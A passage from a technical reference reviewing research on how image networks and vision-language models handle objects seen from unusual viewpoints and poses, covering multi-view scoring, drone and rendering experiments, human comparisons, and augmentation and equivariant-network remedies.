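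When people film an object freely, nobody records the camera's angle, but software can work it out afterwards by matching details between frames. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) used COLMAP for this and sorted MVImgNet's frames by how far the camera had turned since the first frame, in steps of 15 degrees up to 90.

### Scoring a mug from eight angles

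Suppose somebody photographs a mug from eight angles, 45 degrees apart. A network labels seven of the photographs "mug", but labels the one where the handle is hidden behind the mug "bowl". Researchers can score this in several ways. For *N* objects and *V* views, let *y*ᵢⱼ be the network's label for object *i* from view *j*, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be 1 if that label is right and 0 if wrong.

| Measure | Formula | The mug |
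|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over views | (1/*NV*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | 87.5% |
| Worst-view accuracy | minⱼ (1/*N*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ | 0% |
| Share of objects correct from every view | (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | 0% |
| Agreement between neighbouring views | Share of neighbouring pairs with *y*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ | 75% |

(The last view counts as a neighbour of the first, so there are eight pairs. The "bowl" answer disagrees with the answers on both sides of it, which leaves six pairs in agreement.)

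Networks with the same mean accuracy across many objects can behave very differently. The next table gives three ways a network could be right on 87.5% of the photographs of 80 objects.

| Mistakes | Mean accuracy | Worst-view accuracy | Correct from every view | Neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object from one angle, with ten objects missed at each angle | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0% | 75% |
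| Every object from the same angle | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Ten objects from every angle, always with the same wrong name | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

Which score matters depends on the use. A robot that drives round an object and takes a vote among its eight answers would get all 80 objects right in the first two cases, but only 70 in the last. For a robot that gets only one view, the relevant score is mean accuracy. If a burglar can choose the angle at which he shows an object to a security camera, the relevant score is the share of objects identified correctly from every view, which is zero in the first two cases.

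Researchers can measure neighbour agreement on unlabelled pictures. But the last row shows that a network can give the same answer for every pair of neighbouring views and still be wrong. The score also depends on the angle between neighbouring views, since two views 5 degrees apart look more alike than two 45 degrees apart.

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, use a finer version that catches changes too small to alter the answer. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a label. If *f*(*v*) is the list for view *v*, and *N*(*v*) is the set of nearby views, then the instability of the view is

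ins(*v*) = (1/|*N*(*v*)|) Σ *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*)), summed over all *u* in *N*(*v*),

where *d* measures how far apart two lists are. A high value means that a small step to one side changes the network's description of the picture a great deal.

### The drone experiments

Drone photographs provide the most direct test of ImageNet networks. In *OOWL500*, Leung, Ho and colleagues (2021) use a drone costing about $200 that follows coloured tape on the floor around an object on a stand. It stops at eight circles, 45 degrees apart, and takes 30 pictures at each while hovering. Green screens surround the object, and the researchers crop each picture to it, so the background provides almost no clues to the object's identity. Each flight takes about five minutes.

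Leung and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG and ResNet on the 23 classes that their collection shares with ImageNet, after training them further on ImageNet pictures of those classes. The networks averaged 79% on ImageNet's photographs and 33% on the drone's pictures. People, judged by the majority vote of three online workers, scored 88% and 87%. The networks' 46-point drop is about as large as the one first reported on ObjectNet, although the drone's pictures contain no kitchens, clutter or off-centre objects.

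However, the drop isn't all due to the view. A hovering drone wobbles, so its pictures are often blurred or badly exposed, and few ImageNet photographs show an object against a green screen. On ALOI, an older set of studio turntable photographs, the same kinds of network reached 55%. (That test used only 13 classes, which makes it somewhat easier.)

An earlier experiment by the same group separates the effect of a new view from the effect of the wobble. *Catastrophic Child's Play* (Ho, Leung and colleagues, 2019) treats changes of view as attacks that a child could carry out by turning an object round. As the paper defines it, each attack starts from a front view that the network has named correctly. The network then gets a second picture of the same object, taken either from the front again or from one of the other seven angles. The wobble and the green screen are present in both cases,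 so the pictures from the other angles differ from the repeated front shots in their view.

The researchers first checked that the pictures didn't confuse people too. An online worker saw the front view for three quarters of a second, then counted some coloured dots as a distraction. The worker then saw the second picture for the same length of time and said whether it showed the same object. The researchers tested the networks only on pairs that people had judged to show the same object.

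| Second picture | People who said "same object" | Networks, correct name | Networks, worst of five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another shot of the front | 91.6% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| A shot from another angle | 81.5% | 47.2% | 33.0% |

With the wobble alone, the networks failed on about a quarter of the objects they had just recognised. Changing the view as well raised the failure rate by another 26 points. This is much better evidence that view affects recognition than ObjectNet's published gaps, because the objects, labels, lighting and camera are the same in both rows.

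The 26 points, though, measure how often the network stays right when the view changes, which isn't quite the same as how much easier front views are. The experiment starts from front views that the network got right, which favours other front views. Starting from back views it got right might make the front look bad. The check on people is also lenient, since they only had to match two pictures and could have done so by colour. But in the later test, people had to classify the drone's pictures, and they did about as well as on ImageNet's.

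The last column is similar to the share of objects recognised from every view, but it uses five pictures instead of all eight angles. If a network had an independent 47.2% chance of being right on each picture, it would get all five right about 2% of the time (0.472⁵). The actual figure was 33%, so the networks recognised some objects from most sides and others from hardly any. Ho and colleagues found that networks recognised symmetrical objects like bottles, lamps and bowls more reliably across changes of view than telephones, radios and model trains. This is expected when a camera circles an object at a fixed height, because a bottle looks much the same from all eight angles.

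Leung and colleagues report a larger drop, of over 50 points between the front view and the worst angle. But Ho and colleagues chose the front of each object by eye, while Leung and colleagues defined it, for each class, as the angle at which the ImageNet networks scored highest. That definition is open to the same objection as the ranked conditions in ObjectNet. With 20 objects in a class and an average accuracy of 33%, luck alone could put the best of eight angles as much as 15 points above the average. The actual effect of luck is smaller, because the same 20 objects appear at every angle and the accuracy is averaged over three networks, but 26 points is still the safer estimate.

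The networks in both experiments date from 2012 to 2015. When Ho and colleagues also trained networks on drone pictures of other objects from all eight angles, those networks named 79.1% of the new views correctly, so the views that the other networks failed on contain plenty of information.

### Newer models on real video

Michalkiewicz and colleagues tested nine more recent networks on CO3D, whose videos show things like chairs and bottles where people keep them. They calculated the instability of each view and marked the top 3% for each network as unstable. A program then sorted these into accidental views and unusual views. In an accidental view, the camera's direction hides the object's shape, as when a painting seen edge-on looks like a line. The researchers think the unusual views are rare in the network's training pictures.

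| Model | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, with a trained final layer | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| DINOv2, with a trained final layer | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP, with a trained final layer | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 learned from pictures without captions. The scores in the last three rows are so high because the researchers trained a final layer on videos of other objects in the same 50 classes.

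CLIP's accuracy fell by 10 points on unusual views and 30 on accidental ones, so its web-scale training hadn't made it invariant to viewpoint. These losses barely lower its average accuracy when such views are rare. If 97% of views are stable and 3% are accidental, CLIP's mean accuracy is 0.97 × 78.6% + 0.03 × 48.4% = 77.7%, less than a point below its accuracy on stable views alone.

The comparison is also biased towards finding a drop in accuracy. The researchers picked the unstable views because the network's features changed abruptly there, and a network is more likely to be wrong where its prediction is close to changing. They found that blur, upside-down objects and things passing in front of the object had made some of CO3D's views unstable, so not all of the loss comes from the angle.

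The accidental views overlapped only moderately across the nine networks. For an average pair, 52% of the views classed as accidental for either network were classed as accidental for both. For unusual views, the figure was 12%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues argue that accidental views depend on the object's geometry, which is the same for every network, while unusual views also depend on each network's training data. That would fit the idea that photographers' habits shape what networks learn. But the overlap could also be low because the program that sorted the views was unreliable.

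Other researchers found the same problem while working on different tasks. *The Bare Necessities* (2024), a study of how to label the objects in 3D scans of rooms, found that CLIP's label for an object changed even between very similar views. One monitor was labelled "power strip" from one side and "paper cutter" from another, and in many cases only one or a few views produced the right label. Some changes were harmless, such as "armchair" becoming "couch", though strict neighbour agreement would count them as failures. Ruan and colleagues wanted a model to caption pictures of objects from many angles. Its names for the same object varied with the angle, so they had to supply the right class each time. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) still describes inconsistent captions across views as common, and proposes giving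 a robot a memory of the objects it has already seen.

By contrast, *Understanding Museum Exhibits using Vision-Language Reasoning* (2024) found that its models' scores fell only slightly when photographs from other angles replaced the originals, in a test of about 22,000 questions on some 5,000 exhibits. The study attributes the drop to photographs that show less, such as side views of statues. However, these models were built for museum exhibits, and someone chose the extra angles to show the exhibit, so they are unlikely to include views such as the base of a vase.

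Nobody seems to have published the share of objects that the general-purpose models of 2026 name correctly from every view. Recent tests use harder tasks instead. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) requires a model to combine several views of a scene, and on its real-world problems GPT-4o scored 3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60%. A model that fails these problems might still be able to name a single object, such as a mug, from any side.

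### What a network keeps of the angle

A network can give an object the same label from every side while its internal values still change with the angle. Wang and colleagues showed a network a video of a mug turning twice and recorded the 2,048 values in its last hidden layer, just before the labels. Some values were high only when the handle was visible, and others only when it was in front of the mug or behind it. Some stayed high throughout, and some never rose.

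To test how much of this information survives, Borji and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the shooting conditions from AlexNet's features for their toy vehicles. It identified the lighting 100% of the time (20% by chance), the plate's rotation 77% (12.5% by chance) and which camera on the arch took the photograph 62% (9% by chance). Features from an earlier layer gave better predictions than those from a later one, so AlexNet seems to discard the angle gradually as it approaches a label.

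If the features changed in a known, matching way whenever the object turned, the network would be equivariant, and one could calculate from them how far the object had turned. Judging by their answers, current models are far from this. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open vision-language models were 84.2% accurate at telling whether an object had rotated, but only 37.1% accurate at judging whether the rotation was more or less than 90 degrees. Guessing would score 33.3% on the second task, and people scored 93.3%.

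### What the design costs

Controlled photographs show why a network fails, but they cover few objects. The drone collection has 120,000 pictures of only 500 objects, and 30 pictures of a radio from the same stop are nearly identical. Ho and colleagues tested their networks on 92 objects, four from each of 23 classes. If a network got each object either always right or always wrong, the margin of error on the 47.2% would be about 10 points either way, however many pictures the drone took. CO3D and MVImgNet have far more objects, but their makers gave up control over the lighting and the camera's path.

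The larger limitation is the narrow range of angles. The drone flew at one height, so it captured upright objects only from the side. The RGB-D Object Dataset, a well-known turntable collection, has 300 household objects but only three camera heights, according to *Pose Augmentation* (2020). Ruan and colleagues compared OOWL500, CO3D and MVImgNet and found that none covers all directions. Toybox includes views from below, but only for 12 classes, and many of its objects are toys.

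Objects in these collections are therefore seldom upside down or on their sides, the positions that make ObjectNet most unusual. People often see the back of a radio, yet the older networks scored 26 points lower on side and back views than on front views. They might score even lower if the objects were also tipped over, but the drone's pictures can't show whether they would.

Researchers could combine the two designs. ObjectNet's workers could have photographed one mug on one kitchen counter in all 50 rotations, which would have taken 75 minutes at a minute and a half each. Doing this for 20 objects in each of the 113 overlap classes would produce 113,000 photographs. At ObjectNet's rate of 25 cents each, they would cost about $28,000, or $57,000 if half were unusable. Researchers have mostly chosen a cheaper way to see objects from below: rotating 3D models on a computer.

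## Rendered objects turned through every angle

A 3D model is a shell of small triangles with an image of the object's surface stretched over it. A program called a renderer calculates what a camera would see of the model under given lights and against a given background. Renderings are the cleanest test of pose because a researcher can turn a mug by 8 degrees by changing one number, and nothing else in the scene changes. No hand covers part of the mug, and large objects such as school buses are as easy to turn upside down as small ones.

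A network trained on photographs may fail on a rendering because it looks artificial. Researchers call the difference between photographs and renderings the reality gap. They usually check for it by confirming that the network recognises the upright object, but this check is incomplete. For example, someone modelling a bus for a racing game may leave the underside blank, and no upright view would show that.

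### A school bus in three million pictures

For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet, recognised well. Each belonged to a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were things you might see near a road, such as a park bench, an umbrella and a German shepherd.

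Six numbers describe the pose in this experiment. Three give the object's position: left or right, up or down, and distance from the camera. The other three are rotations. For a school bus, yaw is the turn it makes at a corner, pitch raises or lowers its nose, and roll tips it onto its side. (This is a broader meaning of "pose" than elsewhere in this reference, where the word covers rotation only.)

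The researchers drew all six numbers at random a million times for each object, under each of three lighting levels, and rendered the results on a plain grey background. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. In the abstract, the researchers describe this result as networks misclassifying 97% of an object's "pose space".

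That figure also reflects poses in which the object was far away or partly outside the frame. The researchers had checked their 3D models at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, where Inception-v3 recognised 83% of upright, centred views from all around the object. They don't give the full range of distances for the main experiment, but they set up a second renderer to match the first, and it placed objects 2 to 30 units away. If the main range was the same, only a seventh of the random poses were between 4 and 8 units away. Even if all the right answers came from that seventh, the network would have been right on only 22% of the pictures there, so distance can't explain most of the fall from 83%.

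A smaller experiment with balls supports this. A soccer ball looks much the same however it turns, so rotation should have little effect on the results. When Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random search with three soccer balls, the network was wrong only 4% to 5% of the time. It was wrong on almost half of the pictures of a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, but often chose a sensible alternative, such as "golf ball". So neither the renderer nor the range of distances makes recognition impossible, although a soccer ball's pattern may be unusually easy to recognise from far away.

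ImageNet's separate labels for minivans, jeeps, pickups and beach wagons also lower the vehicles' scores, because these types look much alike from below. The researchers called naming an object from an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed task", and they didn't test whether people could do it.

### How small a turn is enough?

Alcorn and colleagues tested the effect of each of the six numbers separately. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had recognised and tried 100 random values for one number while keeping the other five fixed. The table gives the typical result across objects.

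| What changed | Wrong after a random change | Smallest change found to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The starting poses for the last column came from the random search, so many were odd poses that the network happened to get right, surrounded by poses it got wrong. Turning the object 8 degrees from one of these correct poses was often enough to cause a failure. Upright views are much more stable, so the column does not mean that a slight turn makes an upright bus unrecognisable. Later studies found that networks handle turns of up to 10 degrees from upright well.

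The researchers could also steer the network towards a particular wrong answer. If **w** stands for the six pose numbers, *R*(**w**) for the rendered picture and *f*ₜ for the network's confidence in label *t*, the task is to find

**w*** = argmax *f*ₜ(*R*(**w**)),

which is the pose that makes the network most confident in *t*. Their program nudged each number slightly up and down, measured how the confidence changed, moved the object in the direction that helped, and repeated this 100 times. For each object they tried the 50 most common wrong labels. The program reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts for the median case, compared with 78% for random search.

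### Do other networks fail on the same poses?

Alcorn and colleagues collected 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, and tested other networks on them. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses of the same objects wrong, so its errors are little evidence that it shares very specific weaknesses with Inception-v3.

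The wrong labels are better evidence that different networks find some of the same poses difficult. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases and AlexNet did so in 10.1%, although 999 wrong labels were possible. YOLOv3, an object detector with a different design and different training pictures (COCO), also had difficulty with some of the same poses. In tests on the 13 objects it could recognise upright, it was right on 81% of random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognised, but only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had failed on.

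### Are the renderings to blame?

Alcorn and colleagues compared their renderings with photographs in several ways. For 17 further objects, they placed the 3D model in the same pose and setting as in a real photograph. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the rendering the same label in 71% of the 56 pairs.

They also collected 150 web photographs that the network had misclassified, and rendered their own models in the same poses. Where the photograph showed an unusual view, the network got 98.3% of the renderings wrong too. That confirms that such failures happen with real objects. But the test couldn't show whether renderings make unusual poses harder to recognise than they really are, because it included only photographs the network had misclassified. Evidence of that would be photographs of toppled buses, for example, that the network recognises when it gets renderings of the same poses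 wrong.

Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, used a different kind of 3D model, a neural radiance field, which is a network that learns from pictures of an object from many sides and can then produce views from new positions. It can learn from photographs of a real object, so nobody has to build the model by hand. The researchers then ran a search for camera positions from which a classifier fails. Because a single bad viewpoint is hard to reproduce with a real camera, they searched for a whole region of bad viewpoints, with a term in the objective that rewards a wide spread. They used the method to build a test set, ImageNet-V.

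The search treats the bad viewpoints as one cluster, so it can miss others elsewhere around the object, as *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) used several clusters to train networks against the worst viewpoints, and built a larger test set, ImageNet-V+. Neither the search nor worst-view accuracy measures how often a network fails.

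### One axis at a time

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) kept the object centred at a fixed distance so that only its rotation changed. Their test set, ObjectPose, shows 17 objects, including a rocking chair, a table lamp and a tank. Each object made three full turns, in steps of 2 degrees, against each of three backgrounds. Two backgrounds were scenes that suited the object and one was plain grey. That makes 17 × 180 × 3 × 3 = 27,540 pictures.

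The researchers set aside the 1,683 pictures within 10 degrees of upright as a comparison. They used only objects that ResNet-50 recognised in at least 90% of those pictures, and skipped rotations that give ordinary views, such as a truck turning a corner.

All 38 networks tested did worse on the turned objects, with accuracy falling by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The drop was much smaller than in Alcorn's random search, probably because the objects stayed centred and close and turned about only one axis at a time. When the researchers turned the objects about all three axes at once, accuracy fell by a further 6 to 16.5 points.

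Accuracy was lowest around 90 degrees. This makes sense because a tank turned 180 degrees is upside down but still shows its side, with its long edges horizontal, while at 90 degrees it may stand on end or point straight at the camera. For most networks, in-plane rotations were only slightly easier than out-of-plane ones. In-plane rotations hide no surfaces, so hidden surfaces don't explain all of the difficulty. The study doesn't rank yaw, pitch and roll, and couldn't do so cleanly, because the researchers chose different rotations for different objects.

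### Training data and CLIP's surprising result

The networks with the smallest drops in accuracy had trained on very large image collections. The best was EfficientNet-L2, trained on ImageNet and the 300 million pictures of JFT-300M with a method called Noisy Student. It recognised a forklift in all 100 poses the researchers showed it, but mistook a cannon turned by 90 degrees for a harp or a guillotine.

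A large training set wasn't enough on its own. A smaller EfficientNet trained on the same pictures as EfficientNet-L2 did about as well as many networks trained on 14 million pictures. SWAG, a family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, was also fairly robust but didn't beat EfficientNet-L2. EfficientNet-L2's lead may come partly from its Noisy Student training, which included rotated and sheared copies of pictures, while SWAG's training didn't.

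CLIP was the exception among models with very large training sets. Abbas and Deny suggest that this is because nobody had adapted it to ImageNet's labels, but the lack of adaptation would lower its accuracy on upright objects too. Two of the three CLIP models did about as well on the upright objects as on ImageNet, and their accuracy fell when the objects were turned. Mentioning in CLIP's text prompts that the object might be "flipped" or "upside-down" helped only slightly.

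If CLIP had learned to recognise objects in any pose, it should have done well on ObjectPose. Its trouble there suggests that much of its 30-point lead over ResNet-50 on ObjectNet comes from handling small objects, clutter or poor light. But the ObjectNet result came from ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model than any that Abbas and Deny tested, and 17 objects are a small sample for a comparison.

The researchers also looked for the effect in videos of real objects, using ten classes from CO3D. Accuracy averaged only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. The researchers think the drop was small because people filming an object such as a bench walk around it and don't film it from below, though the renderings may also exaggerate the problem.

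### Why pose has no fixed cost

ObjectNet's objects are often both turned and small. Abbas and Deny tested this combination by shrinking the objects as well as rotating them, and found that a simple rule predicts most networks' accuracy:

P(right when turned and small) ≈ P(right when turned) × P(right when small).

Suppose a network recognises every large, upright object, 70% of large, turned ones and 80% of small, upright ones. The rule predicts that it will recognise 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of small, turned objects. Turning an object then lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points if it is large, but only 24 if it is small. Making it small lowers accuracy by 20 points if it is upright and 14 if it is turned.

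So if the rule holds for ObjectNet, its drop of 40 to 45 points doesn't divide into separate shares for pose and size, because the number of points lost to pose depends on what else is difficult about the photographs. Studies that remove the clutter first will report a larger effect of pose than studies that leave it in, even if they test the same network.

### The same renderings for people and networks

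None of this shows whether the turned objects are recognisable at all. Netta Ollikka, Stéphane Deny and colleagues tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without backgrounds and used EfficientNet-L2 to choose the poses. The 147 pictures were 51 upright views, 51 turned views that EfficientNet had recognised and 45 that it hadn't.

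For each picture, people chose between the right name and a wrong one, which was usually EfficientNet's second choice or, where EfficientNet had failed, its wrong answer. Twelve people saw each of their pictures for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering coloured noise. Each person saw 49 of the 147 pictures, with no object in more than one pose, so four people in each group saw any given picture. All 24 then saw their 49 pictures again without a time limit and took an average of 2 seconds per picture.

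| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
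| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would score 50%, though Claude 3 Opus could score less because the researchers counted any other answer as wrong. People who saw a turned object for 40 milliseconds scored 69.8%. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the object, they recognised about 40% of the objects.

People's near-perfect scores without a time limit are the best response to the concern about blank undersides and other modelling flaws, because they show that the renderings contained enough information to choose the right name. But choosing between "stretcher" and "matchstick" is much easier than naming a stretcher unaided, and people could look back at the picture with both names in mind.

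The choice of pictures made the networks look worse. Their scores for turned objects give equal weight to the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, where the five networks averaged 80.0%, and those it had failed on, where they averaged 54.2%. The researchers put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, although that figure is really its drop in accuracy on ObjectPose. If it is roughly right for these objects too, a fairer average is

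0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%.

By the same calculation, GPT-4o would score about 91%. The image networks would still be more than 20 points below people with unlimited time.

Gemini 1.5 was the only model family to match people. Flash scored 97.7%, getting two pictures wrong, both of which EfficientNet had also failed on. The researchers couldn't explain Gemini's performance, because Google had published little about how it trained the model. Its training data may have included more rotated objects, or it may have made better use of the two names it was offered. The data might also have included these same objects, since the 3D models came from a public website.

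### What people do with the extra time

Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need additional mental processing to recognise an object in an unusual pose. Earlier research suggests that signals mainly travel forwards through the brain's visual areas for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, after which later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. The noise that follows the picture seems to disrupt this feedback, so people who see a picture for 40 milliseconds may have to manage largely without it. The image networks in the test have no such feedback and take the same number of steps for every picture.

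Accuracy rose by 19 points on turned objects and by 8 on upright ones when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds, which supports the claim that time matters. The comparison with unlimited time is weaker evidence because people could then also see the two names from the start, no noise followed the picture, and they had seen every picture before.

But people might use the extra time to gather more of the same evidence, from a picture that gives less of it per millisecond, rather than to do something different. Hard pictures in ObjectNet also had longer minimum viewing times, whatever made them hard. The researchers list this explanation alongside feedback and eye movements, and note that feedback could be how the brain gathers the evidence. Eye movements can't explain the whole improvement, because much of it had happened by 150 milliseconds, too early for a second look at the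 object.

Gemini's score also suggests that extra time isn't the only way for machines to cope with unusual poses. Gemini was instructed to answer in one or two words, so it couldn't reason at length in writing first. It presumably did about as much computation on a toppled chair as on an upright one.

People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the image networks, but made different mistakes. To compare mistakes fairly, the researchers corrected for agreement by chance, using

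κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ),

where *c*ₒ is the share of pictures that two viewers both got right or both got wrong, and *c*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two viewers are each right 70% of the time, *c*ₑ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If they actually match on 79% of the pictures, κ is 0.21/0.42 = 0.5. By this measure, the networks agreed with one another significantly more than they agreed with people.

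The researchers think networks rely on details and people on overall structure. Every network labelled a turned stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right. The networks recognized a jellyfish, but people in a hurry often chose "lampshade". These examples fit the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they would have to vary shape and surface separately to test it. People who guess also make erratic mistakes, which lowers their agreement with networks even if both find the same pictures difficult.

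### Models of 2025 and 2026

The 2024 scores are outdated because newer models have replaced all the chatbots in the table. The pictures and code are public, so anyone can repeat the test, but a high score would be hard to interpret because Gemini 1.5 already scored near the maximum and newer models may have trained on the pictures. A more informative test would use unpublished 3D models, draw the poses at random and ask the chatbot to name each object without offering two choices.

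In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered pictures in 49 ways and asked vision-language models multiple-choice questions about them. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, nine models from 2025 and 2026 scored 85% to 91% with the original images. Flipping the pictures upside down lowered their scores more than 39 of the 42 other alterations did at their strongest settings, which included heavy noise and blur.

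Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign that the models strongly expect pictures to be the right way up. Some of the loss may have come from questions about writing, which is harder to read when flipped, or about what is above what, where a flip changes the answer. All nine models were fairly small open ones, so the largest commercial models may do better. A flip also turns the whole picture without revealing any new surfaces, so it doesn't test whether a model can recognise a chair from below.

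## Whether augmentation, multiview training or equivariant networks fix pose failures

If networks do badly on upside-down pictures, the obvious remedy is to turn some of their training pictures upside down. This is a form of augmentation, in which a program alters a training picture, for example by tilting, cropping or recolouring it, and keeps the label. Augmentation takes little effort because nobody has to take new photographs. Two other remedies take more work. Multiview training uses pictures of the same objects from many sides, and equivariant networks have rotation built into their calculations.

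Geometry limits what augmentation and multiview training can do. Turning a picture can produce any in-plane rotation of an object, but not an out-of-plane one, because a photograph of a chair's front doesn't show its underside.

### Tilting the training pictures

Even in-plane rotation is harder to fix than it sounds. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. They combined 31 angles with 25 shifts to make 775 versions of each picture. In the strictest test, a ResNet-50 got credit for a picture only if it labelled all 775 versions correctly.

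| Training | Original pictures | One random tilt and shift | All 775 versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random tilts and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten tilts and shifts | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Randomly tilting and shifting the pictures lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 13 points. Training with random tilts and shifts recovered 5 of those points, but it lowered accuracy on straight pictures by 10 points and hardly helped in the strictest test. The network trained this way was more accurate on tilted pictures than on straight ones. When Engstrom and colleagues showed it several slightly tilted copies of each straight picture and took the most common answer, its accuracy on straight pictures rose to 72.4%.

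The third method worked much better. It made ten random versions of each training picture and trained the network on the version the network handled worst. Training took about six times as long, but accuracy on the original pictures didn't fall. Combining this method with the voting method raised the strictest score to 56%, still 20 points below the network's accuracy on straight pictures.

Tilting a picture can push part of an object out of the frame, so the researchers repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The ordinary network did even worse, classifying all versions correctly for only 15.4% of pictures, so lost pixels don't explain the failures. On handwritten digits, by contrast, plain augmentation raised the strictest score from 26% to 96%, so a remedy's success on simple pictures doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on photographs.

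Larger networks can learn to recognize objects when the whole picture is rotated. Abbas and Deny rotated pictures through 360 degrees and found that the Noisy Student networks, whose training included rotated pictures, were very robust. But the same networks lost accuracy when only the object was rotated and the background stayed upright, and they lost more when the object was rotated in depth.

Rotating a photograph of a kitchen turns the floor and cupboards along with the chair, but when somebody knocks the chair over, the floor stays level. This difference matters for ObjectNet. In Abbas and Deny's study, the strongest networks did better when the background turned with the object, while most of the weaker ones did better when the background stayed upright. Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between object and background caused the strong networks' errors, while the weak ones relied on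 a familiar, upright background. Rotating whole training pictures never produces this mismatch, so it can't make a network robust to it.

Extending augmentation to rotations in depth would take either a huge number of photographs of objects in unusual poses, which Abbas and Deny considered impractical, or a huge collection of good 3D models, which they wrote in 2022 didn't exist.

### Alterations with side effects

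Augmentation can also affect properties that seem unrelated to the alteration. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare each ImageNet validation picture with three typical pictures of its class and decide which of the sixteen factors applied. The researchers then trained many copies of a ResNet-50, changing only the strength of one alteration and the random starting point.

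Randomly cropping the training pictures made the network less sensitive to pose. Random colour changes helped with colour and brightness, and blurring helped with texture, but both made the network more sensitive to pose. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues concluded that every alteration they tried had harmful effects on some other factor.

These results are weaker evidence about ObjectNet than they seem. Annotators marked "pose" both when an object was turned differently and when it was in a different part of the frame, and they did so for about 80% of the pictures. The researchers analyzed only the main difference in each picture, but an object that had only moved within the frame could still count as a change of pose. That may be why cropping helped, since a random crop moves the object around the frame without turning it. The study didn't test rotating the pictures.

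The measure is also relative. The researchers used the error ratio,

(1 − accuracy on pictures with the factor)/(1 − accuracy on all pictures),

which is above 1 if a factor goes with more mistakes than average. Suppose a network is wrong on 20% of the pose pictures and 25% of all pictures, a ratio of 0.80. Colour changes in training then reduce its mistakes on oddly coloured objects, so that it is wrong on only 24% of all pictures. The pose ratio rises to 0.83, although the network makes exactly as many mistakes on pose pictures as before. Some of the reported harm to pose may be of this kind.

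### Building rotation into the network

Instead of hoping that a network learns to handle rotation from examples, one can design it so that it has to. Write *x* for a picture, *T*ᵣ*x* for the same picture after a rotation *r*, and Φ(*x*) for the features that the network calculates from *x*. The network is equivariant if

Φ(*T*ᵣ*x*) = *T*′ᵣΦ(*x*),

where *T*′ᵣ is a fixed rule for changing the features. Turning the picture and then calculating the features gives the same result as calculating the features first and then applying the rule. Invariance is the special case in which the rule leaves the features alone:

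Φ(*T*ᵣ*x*) = Φ(*x*).

Most image networks of the 2010s were already equivariant to shifts. They slide small patterns, called filters, across the picture and record how well each one matches at every position. If a mug moves ten pixels to the right, the matches move with it. But a filter that matches the top edge of a box won't match that edge after a quarter turn moves it to the right side. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) solved this by using four copies of every filter, each rotated a quarter turn from the last.

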